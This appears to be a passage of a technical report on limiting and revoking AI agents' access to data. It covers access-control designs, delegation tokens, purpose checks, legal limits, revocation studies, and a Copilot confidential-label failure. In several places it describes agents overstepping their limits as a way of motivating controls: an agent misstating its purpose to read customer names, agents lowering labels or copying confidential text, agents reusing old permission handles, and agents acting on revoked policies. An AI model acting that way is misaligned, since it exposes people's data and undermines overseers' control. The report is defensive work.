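| Confidential files | 9,500 | 500 |
| Other files | 19,800 | 970,200 |

The program classifies 98 per cent of the files correctly, but it leaves 500 confidential files open to agents, and about two-thirds of the files it flags are harmless. A program that flagged nothing would classify 99 per cent correctly. A buyer should ask for the share of confidential files that the program misses and the share of its flags that are wrong, both measured on the company's own documents.

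The AEGIS Initiative also requires the system to log every label change and forbids an agent from reclassifying data to ease its own access. Otherwise, an agent that could edit labels could open any document by first marking it "public". As worded, however, the rule does not stop an agent from lowering a label for another agent's benefit or copying confidential text into a new, unlabeled file. It would be safer to let agents raise labels but never lower them, and to give every file an agent creates a restrictive label until someone reviews it.

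### The Copilot label failure

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can search a user's mail and documents, summarised emails labelled confidential. The customers had set up a data loss prevention policy that should have excluded anything with that label from Copilot's processing. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a notice of 3 February in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not seem to be affected.

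Customers reported the problem on 21 January. According to The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft identified the fault and began to deploy a fix within three hours of logging it on 3 February, but was still monitoring the fix on 19 February. It is unclear whether the fault began on 21 January or earlier.

In a statement that Fox News published, Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The users had written the emails themselves, so this is a reasonable point about disclosure to other people. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations.

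But the label was meant to restrict Copilot, whatever its user was allowed to read. A registry that treats the software as a separate reader, as AEGIS does, would count each of these summaries as an unauthorised read. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact". That can be true of the policies as written, but the software did not apply them to two folders.

Complete mediation failed because the label check did not cover every route to the mail. A routine test might have helped, though more careful labelling would not have. A simple test would be to put a harmless labelled message in every folder and regularly ask the assistant about it. Office 365 for IT Pros ran such a test after the fix, with an email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal email on the subject but could not disclose the content. The block worked, although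 the reply revealed that the email existed.

### The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework

Ratings and labels do not determine which safeguards an organisation should adopt. The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework links them to safeguards. Khoo and colleagues developed it largely at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. The December 2025 version of LatticeFlow AI's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* lists 46 risks. In ARC, a "capability" is a kind of task a system can do by itself, not a permission in a registry.

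The framework sorts these capabilities into three groups. Cognitive capabilities include planning, delegating work and choosing tools. Interaction capabilities cover exchanges with people and other systems, such as conversation, payments and web searches. Operational capabilities are running code, managing systems, and "File & Data Management", which combines reading and querying data with changing it. Reads end up in several places:

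| How the agent reads | ARC capability | Group | Risks listed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a file or queries a database | File & Data Management | operational | lost data, overload, exposure of sensitive data, malicious content |
| Calls an API | Other Programmatic Interfaces | interaction | incorrect use of an unfamiliar interface |
| Searches the web | Internet & Search Access | interaction | malicious websites, unreliable information |
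| Operates a computer's screen | Computer Use | interaction | malicious content, exposure of sensitive data |

File & Data Management lists exposure and malicious content as separate risks, which matches the distinction between disclosure and influence. The API row lists neither. If the report agent gets contract 4471 through the customer-records service, a developer who follows the list literally could declare only the API capability and miss both risks. A sensible developer would also declare File & Data Management, as GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* does for an agent that searches an internal knowledge base. Similarly, the framework lists leaked payment credentials under business transactions, so that risk would be missing from the list for an agent that can read a file with a payment key but cannot make payments.

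GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* distinguishes these capability-specific risks from baseline risks, which apply to every agent. For each risk, a team scores impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, then adopts the controls for every risk whose scores reach the thresholds set by the organisation. For exposure through files and databases, the controls include detecting personal data in what the agent reads and withholding sensitive data unless the task strictly requires it. For malicious files, the team should block unknown or external files until it has scanned them. Khoo and colleagues divide all controls into those that are mandatory, those that a team should adopt or adapt, and those recommended for high-risk systems.

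In Khoo and colleagues' worked example, a research agent that searches the web has 38 applicable risks, of which ten reach the thresholds and lead to 17 controls. A second example agent has 48 applicable risks, although the published list contains only 46. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that the framework, a systematic checklist, has not been evaluated empirically. There is no evidence yet that teams who use it have fewer incidents.

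The choice of threshold can determine whether a rare but serious read requires controls. The research agent's thresholds are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and a risk must reach both. Suppose a team gives the theft of a stored password an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2. The risk falls below the likelihood threshold, so the team need not adopt any controls for it. GovTech Singapore writes the threshold in another example as "3*3". If that means a product of 9, the password risk meets the threshold with a score of 5 × 2 = 10. An organisation that prefers separate thresholds should exempt credentials from the likelihood test, because a single successful read can give an attacker all the access the credential permits.

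## How can access be tied to a person, a task and a purpose?

The risk of letting an agent read a record also depends on whom the agent is working for. The head of support might be allowed to see individual refund records when a temporary clerk is not, yet both might use the same agent. If the agent's grant covers those records, the clerk can see them by asking the agent.

The usual remedy is delegation, in which a person lends an agent part of their own access for a task. Let *U* be everything the user may read, *C* the ceiling that the registry sets for the agent whoever it works for, and *T* what the task needs. The agent should be able to read only

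*R* = *U* ∩ *C* ∩ *T*,

that is, the data that belongs to all three sets. Suppose a user can read 10,000 files, the agent's role covers 400 and the report needs 3. If the user and the role both have access to those three files, the agent can read exactly three. With the user's full access it could also read 9,997 files that it doesn't need, and with the whole role it could read 397.

The overlap between the files allowed to the role, the user and the task matters as well as the number of files in each set. The user may have access to only 380 of the role's 400 files, and one of the three files needed for the report may be among the other 20. In that case, the agent gets two files and should note in the report that the third is missing. If it used its role's access to open the third, the user would receive the contents of a file they are not allowed to read.

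A company can look up *U* in its permission system and *C* in its registry. *T* is harder to establish, because an agent often discovers what it needs as it works. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), includes among its open questions how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

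### When the agent borrows somebody's access

The simplest arrangement is to let the agent log in as the user, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) calls impersonation. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. With impersonation, a service cannot distinguish the agent from the user, so it can't enforce the limit on what the agent may access, and its log attributes every read to the user. People also tend to have access they never use. A manager who has changed departments twice may still be able to open files from both former departments but have no reason to. An agent using the manager's login to search for a customer's name will open whatever matches, including files from those departments.

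A shared service account belongs to no particular person. To serve all its users, it needs access to anything that any of them might legitimately request. If one user can read 10,000 files and another 2,000, with 1,500 in common, the account needs access to 10,500. The second user can then reach 8,500 files through the agent that he couldn't open himself. Shared accounts also leave poor records. In the expense-report example in SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key*, the log shows that the agent's account called the expenses service, but not whose expense prompted the call.

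The people who receive an agent's output matter as much as the person who asks for it. South advises organisations to keep an agent's permissions consistent with those of the users who will see its results. If the two users above both receive a report, it should draw only on the 1,500 files that both may read. A third reader could reduce that number further, and someone who joins a group chat might also see earlier answers. South found no popular protocol for agents that serve several people with different permissions. Until one exists, writing separate reports may be simpler.

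### Tokens that carry limits

OAuth is the standard way to let one program use data held by another without sharing the user's password. The user logs in at an authorisation server and approves a list of permissions. The server then issues an access token, which the program presents with each request. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a human is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. Without changes to OAuth, developers end up letting the agent reuse the user's own token or giving it a long-lived key with broad access.

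OAuth lets access continue after the user goes offline, so the first assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. The head of support could approve the ticket report in advance and be asleep when it runs. But she would have to approve it before anyone knew which contracts the agent would request, so her approval would probably be too broad.

An on-behalf-of token addresses impersonation by naming both the user and the agent. A service that receives one can apply both sets of limits and log both names. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a fuller version with three tokens:

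1. The user logs in and receives an ordinary identity token.
2. The user registers the agent, which has its own identity token with details such as its known limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, until when, and optionally for what goal.

Before granting access, a service checks that the delegation token refers to a valid user and agent, and that the request is within the token's limits. Because the user signs the token, the agent cannot widen those limits by itself.

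Agents also pass work to other agents, and each one should receive no more access than the agent that hands over the work. Macaroons, a token format that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, achieve this with a chain of codes. They use HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and a text. Nobody can feasibly produce the code without the key or recover the key from the code. A service with a secret key *k* issues a token with the identifier *id* and the code

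*s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*k*, *id*).

Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction *c*<sub>1</sub>, then *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on, each time using the last code as the key for the next:

*s*<sub>i</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>i−1</sub>, *c*<sub>i</sub>).

Suppose the report agent holds a token for the customer file store. It adds the restriction "only contract 4471" and passes the restricted token, with *s*<sub>1</sub> but not *s*<sub>0</sub>, to an agent that writes summaries. The second agent could add "only before noon", but it would need *s*<sub>0</sub> to remove the contract restriction. The file store holds *k*, so it can recompute the chain and check each restriction. All the restrictions must be met, so adding one can never expand access.

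Other designs issue a new token with its own stated scope at every step. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, requires each step to reduce the scope. The service then has to compare the old scope with the new one, and Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that whether a step narrows access depends on the domain. A program can easily tell that 1,500 dollars is less than 5,000, but it may have to look up every customer to tell whether all "customers with open disputes" are also "customers who filed tickets in October".

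Making each delegated grant smaller than the one it came from does not limit the total. In Subramanian and Sengupta's travel example, a user gives a coordinating agent a budget of 5,000 dollars, and that agent gives 1,500 of it to a flight-booking agent. If it gave 1,500 to each of four agents, every grant would pass the check, but together the agents could spend 6,000. The same problem arises with reading data, for example if an agent that may open 400 customers' files lets three helpers open 200 each. As with a privacy budget, the grants need to share one counter. *Governed Action Protocol (GAP)* (Shovan, 2026) describes a draft protocol that includes this as an option.

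Narrowing does not correct a first grant that was too broad. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which a model chooses the scope by comparing the available permissions with the task description. Cryptography can stop later agents from exceeding that scope, but it cannot show that the model chose well.

South and colleagues would let a user describe the limits in ordinary language, have a model translate them into exact rules, and ask the user to review the result. They consider ordinary language too ambiguous to enforce alone, since a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. In their example, a user gives an agent access to a project's directories but not to its financial folders, and the model produces a rule that denies `financials2023`. The user may well approve the rule because it is correct at the time. But if the rules permit everything else in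 the project, the agent will be able to read a folder called `financials2027` that is created later. Under default deny, the agent could not read the new folder unless a rule allowed it.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

NIST wrote in August that organisations can already issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that work only with a particular service, but warned that adopting modern protocols does not automatically fix overly broad access. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has published standards for OAuth, for an extension that exchanges a token for a narrower one, and for Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that describes permissions in detail. A company could use Rich Authorization Requests to name a single contract.

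Agreement on how to combine these parts for agents is still some way off. NIST's February concept paper drew more than 600 responses. In October, NIST published ten design tenets. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them as treating each agent as an accountable identity with minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. A demonstration project is meant to produce a practice guide, but the abstract of a November talk, Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, still described the project as planned.

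The project may offer limited help with controlling what agents read, because the concept paper's proposed scope excludes retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and gives them to a model to answer from. Such a system can expose a payroll file as easily as an agent that also sends mail. The paper includes questions about how to rate data that an agent has aggregated and whether a user may see the combined answer, but it doesn't resolve them.

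*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) describes a system in which a child agent can never hold a capability that its parent lacks. It is an individual internet draft, which has no formal standing because anyone can submit one to the IETF. Its header lists "Standards Track" as the intended status, but that is Singla's aim and does not mean the IETF has endorsed it. The draft states that it should be cited only as "work in progress". The same applies to Shovan's draft.

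| Work | Subject | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and the two extensions | issuing, exchanging and detailing tokens | published IETF standards |
| NIST's report on protecting tokens | signing keys, token checks and lifetimes | final since September 2026 |
| NIST's ten tenets | principles for agent identity | published on a NIST blog, October 2026 |
| NIST's demonstration project | worked examples for organisations | planned |
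| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | governance of agents, including identity | voluntary guidance |
| Singla; Shovan | complete protocols for agents | individual drafts with no formal standing |

Every limit in a signed token depends on the signing key. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which intruders forged tokens with a stolen key and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. The NIST and CISA report mainly covers tokens that services verify with a public key. Macaroons use a shared secret, so they fall outside its main scope.

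Singapore's framework, which the regulator IMDA published in January 2026, comes closest to stating the first part of the intersection rule. It advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and record delegations. Its rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

### Purpose as a condition of access

An agent can read a file that both it and its user are allowed to access, but do so for a purpose that isn't allowed. The company may want its agent to read complaints for the monthly report but not to look for customers who might buy an upgrade. The three sets do not prevent the second use if the user has access to the complaints for both tasks.

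Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, make the purpose part of the access decision. Data has intended purposes, which state what people may and may not use it for. Each request has an access purpose, the reason for that particular read. Both come from a purpose tree, in which general purposes branch into specific ones. The company's tree might look like this:

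- Business
  - Support
    - Complaint handling
    - Reporting
  - Marketing
    - Own offers
    - Partner offers

Let *A* be the allowed purposes and *P* the prohibited ones. An allowed purpose covers everything below it, while a prohibited one rules out everything below and above it. The access purpose must therefore belong to

*A*<sup>↓</sup> ∖ *P*<sup>↕</sup>,

where ↓ adds all descendants and ↕ adds all descendants and ancestors. Suppose the company allows the use of complaints for Support and Marketing but prohibits Partner offers. An agent may then read them for Support, for either of its branches, or for Own offers. It may not read them for Marketing in general, even though the company listed Marketing as allowed, because that purpose could include partner offers. A vague purpose therefore gets less access than a precise one, which gives developers a reason to be specific.

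The system still has to determine the real purpose. Byun and colleagues considered asking the user, attaching a purpose to each application, and inferring it from circumstances such as the user's job and the time of day. They chose to have users state a purpose and to check whether the user's role permits it. This limits the purposes a user can claim, but a user can still falsely state any purpose the role permits.

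The gap between stated and actual purpose is wider with agents. Suppose the report agent may work under two purposes, Reporting and Complaint handling, and only Complaint handling allows it to read customers' names. While compiling the monthly counts, the agent decides that names would be useful and states its purpose as "Complaint handling". The check succeeds because the agent's role permits that purpose. The agent may do this without bad intent, because it may regard any work on complaints as handling them. Text in a ticket could also lead it to state a different purpose. A signature on the request would prove that the agent made the statement, but not that the statement was true.

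Including a purpose in a token helps only if someone other than the agent sets that purpose. Subramanian and Sengupta's tokens can include the purpose in the limits the user signs, and Singla's draft allows an agent only the capabilities it needs for its declared purpose. Even then, the service can check a request against the purpose stated in the token but cannot see what the agent does with the data.

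| Who sets the purpose | What the system can check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | whether the agent may claim this purpose | a mistake or misleading text changes the claim |
| The user | who gave the task, and whether they may give it | a vague description, or approval without reading |
| The orchestrating system | which job started the agent | people put the job's output to a new use |
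| A committee | a written plan, against the conditions on the data | slow decisions, and no view of later use |

An orchestrating system is the software that starts agents and assigns their work. For the ticket report, a simple scheduler could attach the purpose "Reporting" to the job on the first of each month, and the gateway would ignore any other purpose the agent stated. The scheduler's label is better evidence of purpose than the agent's own account, because neither the agent nor the tickets can change it. This advantage disappears if the orchestrator is a language model that chooses the purpose after reading the same tickets.

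For tasks that can't be scheduled, the user is the natural source of approval, as long as the system doesn't ask so often that the user approves without thinking. NIST's August post, quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*, lists overuse of human approvals among poor practices. One approval for each task is more realistic than one for each file. Committee approval makes sense for medical records and similar data, where the protection justifies a wait of several days.

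### The Data Use Ontology

Genomics has for years had a vocabulary for stating the purposes for which data may be used. People who give samples for research consent to particular uses, and a data access committee traditionally reads every request to check that it fits that consent. The Data Use Ontology, a standard of the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, replaces much of the free text in consent forms with coded terms. Its main permissions include general research use, health or medical research, and research on a specific disease. Other terms add conditions, such as non-commercial use only or approval by an ethics board. Lawson and colleagues (2021) reported in *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* that institutions had used it to label more than 200,000 datasets.

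A data set might be available only for non-commercial research on diabetes. Software can match a university's diabetes study to this data set and reject a study of asthma or a drug company's commercial project. If the data set were available for health research in general, the asthma study would pass, because the vocabulary places disease-specific research under health research.

In *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight*, Cabili and colleagues (2021) tested such matching on data from the Broad Institute, a large genomics centre. They could express 118 of 123 sets of data conditions and all 52 research proposals in the coded terms. The software's decisions then matched the committee's in every case they compared. The sample was small and came from one institution, but the result suggests that software can compare purposes well once people have coded them carefully.

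The software does not test whether the researcher is telling the truth. That assurance comes from the researcher having a name and an employer, signing an agreement, and risking the loss of access for breaking it. An agent has no career to protect, so a laboratory that used one to request data would need a researcher to submit the purpose and take responsibility for it. A company could copy the method with a dozen purposes for its most sensitive data, but it would gain little from assigning a purpose code to every read, including reads of trivial information.

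### Legal limits

EU law limits the purposes for which an agent may read personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes "retrieval" and "consultation" in its definition of processing, so a read counts as processing even if the agent discloses nothing. Under purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not process it further in a way incompatible with them. Data minimisation requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes.

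A customer who complains about a broken monitor would expect the company to count the complaint among its product faults. Searching the same complaints for sales prospects is harder to justify. Without consent or a specific law to rely on, the company would have to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, how it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences and the existing safeguards. Minimisation applies even to the monthly report: if counts by product are enough, the company should not give the agent names and complaint texts just to make the query easier to write. The GDPR also requires organisations to process, by default, only the data necessary for each specific purpose, which supports narrow grants and default deny.

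Regulators have begun to apply these principles to agents. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (2026), in *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI*, warns that organisations may define purposes too broadly to leave room for open-ended tasks, and that agents may process more personal information than their instructions require. The report covers emerging risks and is not formal guidance, but both warnings apply to a registry. A grant for "business operations" would permit almost any read, so the purpose check would block almost nothing.

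In the United States, the privacy rule under the health-data law HIPAA requires hospitals, insurers and certain others to make reasonable efforts to limit health information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. There are exceptions, including:

- disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, and requests by one;
- disclosures to the patient;
- uses and disclosures that the patient has authorised;
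- disclosures to the federal health department for enforcement;
- uses and disclosures that the law requires.

The treatment exception covers disclosures to providers and requests by them, but it does not mention a hospital's internal uses. For these, the hospital must identify which staff need access, to which categories of information and under what conditions. It also needs a specific justification for using an entire medical record. Its policy may allow a doctor to see the whole record of a patient under her care, but that would not justify giving an agent access to every patient's records, as happens in South and colleagues' telemedicine example when the agent logs in to the portal with a doctor's credentials. The rule's staffing provisions concern people, so the safest reading is that an agent should get no more than the staff member needs for the task.

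A registry can help an organisation demonstrate compliance. If every read goes through the enforcement point, the registry and its records can show which data an agent was allowed to read, who approved the access, for what stated purpose, and that the gateway refused requests outside those limits. They cannot show that the purpose was lawful or that the agent needed the data. If an agent opens 40 contracts with valid grants and uses three of them in its report, the records will show 40 authorised reads. Someone has to compare them with the report to find out whether the other 37 were necessary. Even if the report used all 40, this comparison would not reveal that the sales department later used the report to choose whom to call.

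## What does revocation achieve after data has been read?

Once an agent has read data, it no longer needs permission to read it, so revoking that permission does not stop the agent from using the data. Suppose an administrator notices that the report agent's grant covers the full text of complaints, and revokes it after the agent has read 400 of them. The agent cannot open another complaint, but it can still quote, summarise or mail those 400. Revoking its permission to send mail would stop it from sending more messages, but would not recall those already sent.

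Revoking an agent's access protects only the data it has not yet read. A table of October's refunds stops changing when the month closes, so revoking access after the agent has read the whole table protects nothing. A mailbox receives new messages every day, so revoking access to it still protects future messages.

According to Zhou and Zhang, what revocation can do depends on the stage of the operation. It can block future reads, but data that the workflow has already stored needs separate controls on its use and release. If the agent has submitted a request to another service, withdrawing the agent's credential does not cancel the request, so stopping it requires that service's cooperation. Revoking access cannot recall information that a recipient already has. An operation may be at all these stages when access is revoked. At 10:05, for example, the agent might have 400 complaints in its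 context, an export under way and a summary already in the head of support's inbox.

### Where the data may remain

| Location | What the company can still control |
|---|---|
| The agent's context | end the session, or remove the passages before the next step |
| Long-term memory | delete the entries, or block their retrieval |
| Caches | clear them, or check the current grant before returning a stored result |
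| Search indexes | remove the extracted passages as well as the link to the document |
| Drafts and summaries | delete them, or hold them back from release |
| Other agents | withdraw delegated grants and clear those agents' copies too |
| Recipients | ask for deletion, or rely on a contract |
| Trained weights | stop using the model, or retrain it without the data |

Removing a passage from the context can leave its content behind, because the agent may have repeated it in its notes or in a message to another agent. Starting a new session avoids this problem unless the session loads the old memory.

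Marking a memory entry as withdrawn may also fail. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five systems that store facts for agents between sessions. They loaded each with an old company policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and let a model choose an action based on what the memory returned. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy allowed staff to send personal data to outside vendors and the new one forbade it.

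No system enforced revocation in every case. Sometimes the system never recorded that the old policy was invalid. Zep marked it invalid internally but did not show the mark to the application, while Graphiti showed the mark but returned the old policy by default. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the old one first in every scenario. With these two, agents took the forbidden action in more than 40% of trials. The paper's abstract overstates the result by saying that no system enforces revocation by default, because the paper describes a third product, mem0, as withholding revoked records by default.

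These tests covered outdated facts but not withdrawn read grants, which are harder to handle. Shen and colleagues propose a guard that inspects each record before the agent receives it. The guard withholds a record that is visibly marked as revoked or that conflicts with its replacement. If the agent read a complaint under a grant that was later revoked, the complaint would have no replacement to conflict with, so the guard could withhold it only if it were marked. To make that possible, the memory would have to store, with each entry, the grant under which the agent read it.

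Derived material needs the same treatment. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, infers that copies, summaries and derived rules all need separate checks, because removing the source may not remove its influence. After reading the complaints, the report agent might have saved a rule to treat anything from a certain hospital as urgent. Deleting the complaints would leave that rule, which reveals that the hospital complained. The survey therefore says recovery should cover every copy of the record and everything derived from it that the system can find. A system can find a summary that lists its sources, but it may well miss a paraphrase in an agent's notes.

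### How systems stop the next read

Expiry is the simplest method, because it works even when a service has lost contact with the registry. But a service that checks only the token will accept it until it expires, whatever the administrator has decided since. Let *d* be the delay before revocation takes effect, *q* the number of queries per second and *m* the maximum number of rows per query. The agent can still collect up to

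*d* · *q* · *m*

rows. With a five-minute token, one query per second and a cap of 500 rows, that is 150,000 rows. Allowing only one query per minute would reduce it to 2,500, so a rate limit can compensate for slow revocation.

Some credentials expire unless renewed regularly. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an earlier design in which an agent's credential depends on regular proof that its parent agent is still active. If the parent stops, its descendants lose access within a known period, as long as the design's assumptions about timing and keys hold.

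A revocation list can end access before a token expires. Each service checks incoming tokens against the list of withdrawn ones and refuses any match. The list can stay short because entries are no longer needed once their tokens expire, but every service needs an up-to-date copy.

Capability tokens are hard to withdraw because their holders may have passed on copies. Redell proposed another solution to this in 1974, in which the owner issues a token for an intermediate object that points to the file, instead of a token for the file itself. Destroying the intermediate object makes every copy of the token useless. The report agent and the billing program would each need their own intermediate object, because destroying a shared one would cut off both.

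With a live registry, as in AEGIS, the gateway can refuse the next read as soon as the registry changes. If it cannot reach the registry, it must either refuse all reads or rely on old information.

Large systems keep many copies of their permissions, and changes take time to reach them all. Google designed Zanzibar, its shared permission system, to deal with what it calls the "new enemy" problem. For example, if an administrator removes an agent from a folder and a manager then adds a list of planned redundancies, a server with the new file but the old permissions would show the agent the list. Zanzibar lets an application store a time marker with each new version of its content, and later checks must use permissions at least as recent as that marker. Zanzibar may still apply slightly old permissions to older content, which is a sensible compromise for reads because the agent could have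 read that content before its removal.

### Requests already under way

Suppose the report agent requests an export of the ticket table at 11:58, an administrator revokes its grant at noon, and the export service delivers the file at 12:05. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows why the usual signs of a successful shutdown can be misleading. A controller may receive confirmation of a cancellation, revoke the agent's token and see its process exit while a queue on another system still holds the work.

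Their remedy has two main parts. A *cut* in the central record prevents anyone from issuing new authority under the old grant. A *fence* at each service then refuses remaining work that depends on that grant. Work that another valid grant independently supports may continue, but only after the system explicitly reassigns it to that other grant. If a service can't provide the necessary evidence, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success.

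Zhu and Wang tested this with prepared scenarios that involved no real outside services. Two runs with only a cancellation and one with only a cut accepted an effect that was already scheduled. Two runs with both a cut and a fence rejected it. All 17 recorded outcomes matched the expected ones. The results confirm the logic of the design but don't show how many commercial services could install such a fence.

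For a read, the service should check whether access has been revoked at the point where it sends results. Checking only when the query starts would let a long export continue after revocation. The later check can stop a file that the service has not yet delivered, but if the file has already arrived, the company has to deal with it as a retained copy.

### Is revocation immediate in AEGIS?

Article I of the charter states that revocation takes effect immediately. According to the AEGIS Initiative, the system reloads the registry on each evaluation cycle, so a change requires no restart. A fuller version of the article allows no grace period and requires the system to refuse the agent at the next evaluation, even if the agent's session is still open. A single gateway with a single registry can meet this requirement for new requests.

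The revocation chapter of AEGIS's *AIAM-1* (2026) also covers requests already in the system. The gateway must deny a request it has received but not yet executed if the agent no longer has authority, and it must re-evaluate requests that are waiting for a human's approval. The chapter says revocation must not be "eventually consistent", meaning that separate copies of the registry agree only after some time. In practice, though, it allows eventual consistency with a deadline, because it acknowledges that one node may refuse an agent while another still admits it, and requires each implementer to publish the maximum time a revocation takes to reach every node.

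A kill switch, which stops everything an agent is doing, has a deadline of 60 seconds. At one query per second and 500 rows per query, an agent could collect 30,000 rows in that time. AEGIS sets no maximum delay for revoking a single grant, so an implementer could publish a delay of a day and still satisfy that rule. It would be more accurate to show a grant as "being revoked" until every node has confirmed the change. AIAM-1 already requires a way to verify this.

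The Agent Identity Protocol, an individual draft that the IETF (2026) hosts, says that a compromised agent may be "immediately revoked", but the revocation can take up to a set time to reach the agent's child agents.

AIAM-1 protects against any action that has not yet "committed" when the grant is revoked. A payment commits when the money moves. A query changes nothing, so its commit point is less obvious. If the database has found the rows but the tool proxy has not passed them on, revocation can still prevent the disclosure. The proxy should therefore check the grant again just before it releases the results, or before each batch if the result is long.

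The chapter has no rule for data that an agent has already read. In its worked example, a compromised agent is extracting data through `telemetry.query`. The kill switch ends the agent's sessions, withdraws the authority it delegated and denies its pending requests. Recovery consists of a new identity, new grants and a new session. The procedure does not require anyone to find out what data the agent had collected or where it had put it.

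### PORTICO: permission for one part of a task

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) deals with agents that keep a permission after finishing the work that required it. The paper's system, PORTICO, sits between a coding agent and its tools. In the main example, the agent has to add a time limit to one program file and carry the change over to a second file, which converts data for storage. The agent needs the second file for only part of the task.

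1. A task contract lists what the agent may use from the start: the first file, its test file and the command that runs the tests. It also lists the second file as available on request, certain notes as forbidden, and the events that end temporary access.
2. The agent requests access to the second file. The request can select a rule that the contract already contains, but it cannot create a new one.
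3. PORTICO grants access and issues handles, which are opaque references to the file. Each handle works only for this task, this file, one type of access and the current episode, meaning the period that the grant covers.
4. The agent reads and edits the file through these handles.
5. The tests pass, which closes the episode. PORTICO removes the handles from the tools that the agent can see.
6. If the agent tries an old handle again, PORTICO refuses it before anything happens.

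The event that closes an episode must come from a trusted source, such as the program that runs the tests or an authenticated person. If the agent writes that it has finished, or that it needs more time, PORTICO records the text but doesn't act on it. Opening the file again requires a new grant, based on a new trusted event.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same grants at the same moments but never revoked them. Another version kept PORTICO's rules and revocation but showed the agent a much broader range of actions, including many that PORTICO would refuse.

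| Measure | PORTICO | No revocation | Broad view, same rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later rereads permitted | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | not part of this comparison |
| Forbidden writes after closure | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | not part of this comparison |
| Forbidden proposals blocked, 20 runs | 67 | 60 | 84 |
| Forbidden proposals blocked, second check | 48 | not part of this comparison | 39 |

Only the first row is specifically about reading. The second comes from scripted attempts to write through an old handle. The result was the same in further tests with file changes, version control and network access, where PORTICO allowed none of six late effects and the version without revocation allowed all six. These results follow closely from the design, since the two systems differ only in whether the old handle still works. They confirm that PORTICO does what it should, but do not measure how often an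 agent would misuse an old permission in ordinary work.

The figures for blocked proposals are weaker evidence. Results are mixed on whether agents make fewer forbidden attempts when they see fewer options. Blocked proposals dropped from 84 to 67, but the second check, on eight other episodes, found the opposite, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim a general effect. A low number does not by itself indicate better control, since the system without revocation had the fewest blocked proposals in the first comparison.

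PORTICO keeps a file unchanged by refusing a late write, but if it refuses a late reread, the agent may still have the contents from the first read, because PORTICO leaves the agent's context intact. Refusing the reread withholds information only if the file has changed since then or the agent has lost the earlier text.

PORTICO processes requests one at a time. A system that handles several at once would have to check the handle again immediately before each effect, or a call it had already approved could continue after closure. Closing access early can also prevent an agent from finishing its task. In supplementary tests on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, compared with all 42 without revocation. Some contracts ended access too soon or gave the agent no way to renew it. Santos-Grueiro did not test databases, where a handle for "the ticket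 table" would be far less specific than a handle for one file.

### What the system must remember about grants

Revocation becomes harder when agents pass authority to one another. AIAM-1 withdraws authority that an agent received from a revoked source but keeps the agent's independent grants. By default, the withdrawal continues down the whole chain, although AEGIS allows exceptions with a recorded justification. The registry has to record where each permission came from to apply this rule.

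*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) studies what a system must know to revoke access correctly. Suppose a company gives a manager's agent access to a dataset, and that agent passes the access to an export agent. In a second case, the company has also granted the export agent access directly. Both agents have access in both cases, so a list of current permissions looks the same. If the company then revokes the manager's agent's access, the export agent loses access in the first case but keeps it in the second.

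They define the necessary information by looking at possible futures. Let *h* be the history of grants, revocations and uses so far, and *z* a possible continuation. The *residual authorisation state* is

ρ(*h*) = { *z* : *h* followed by *z* is valid }.

A system can store two histories as the same state only if exactly the same sequences of later actions are valid after both. In the example, revoking the manager's agent and then letting the export agent read is valid in the second case but not in the first, so the system must store the two cases differently.

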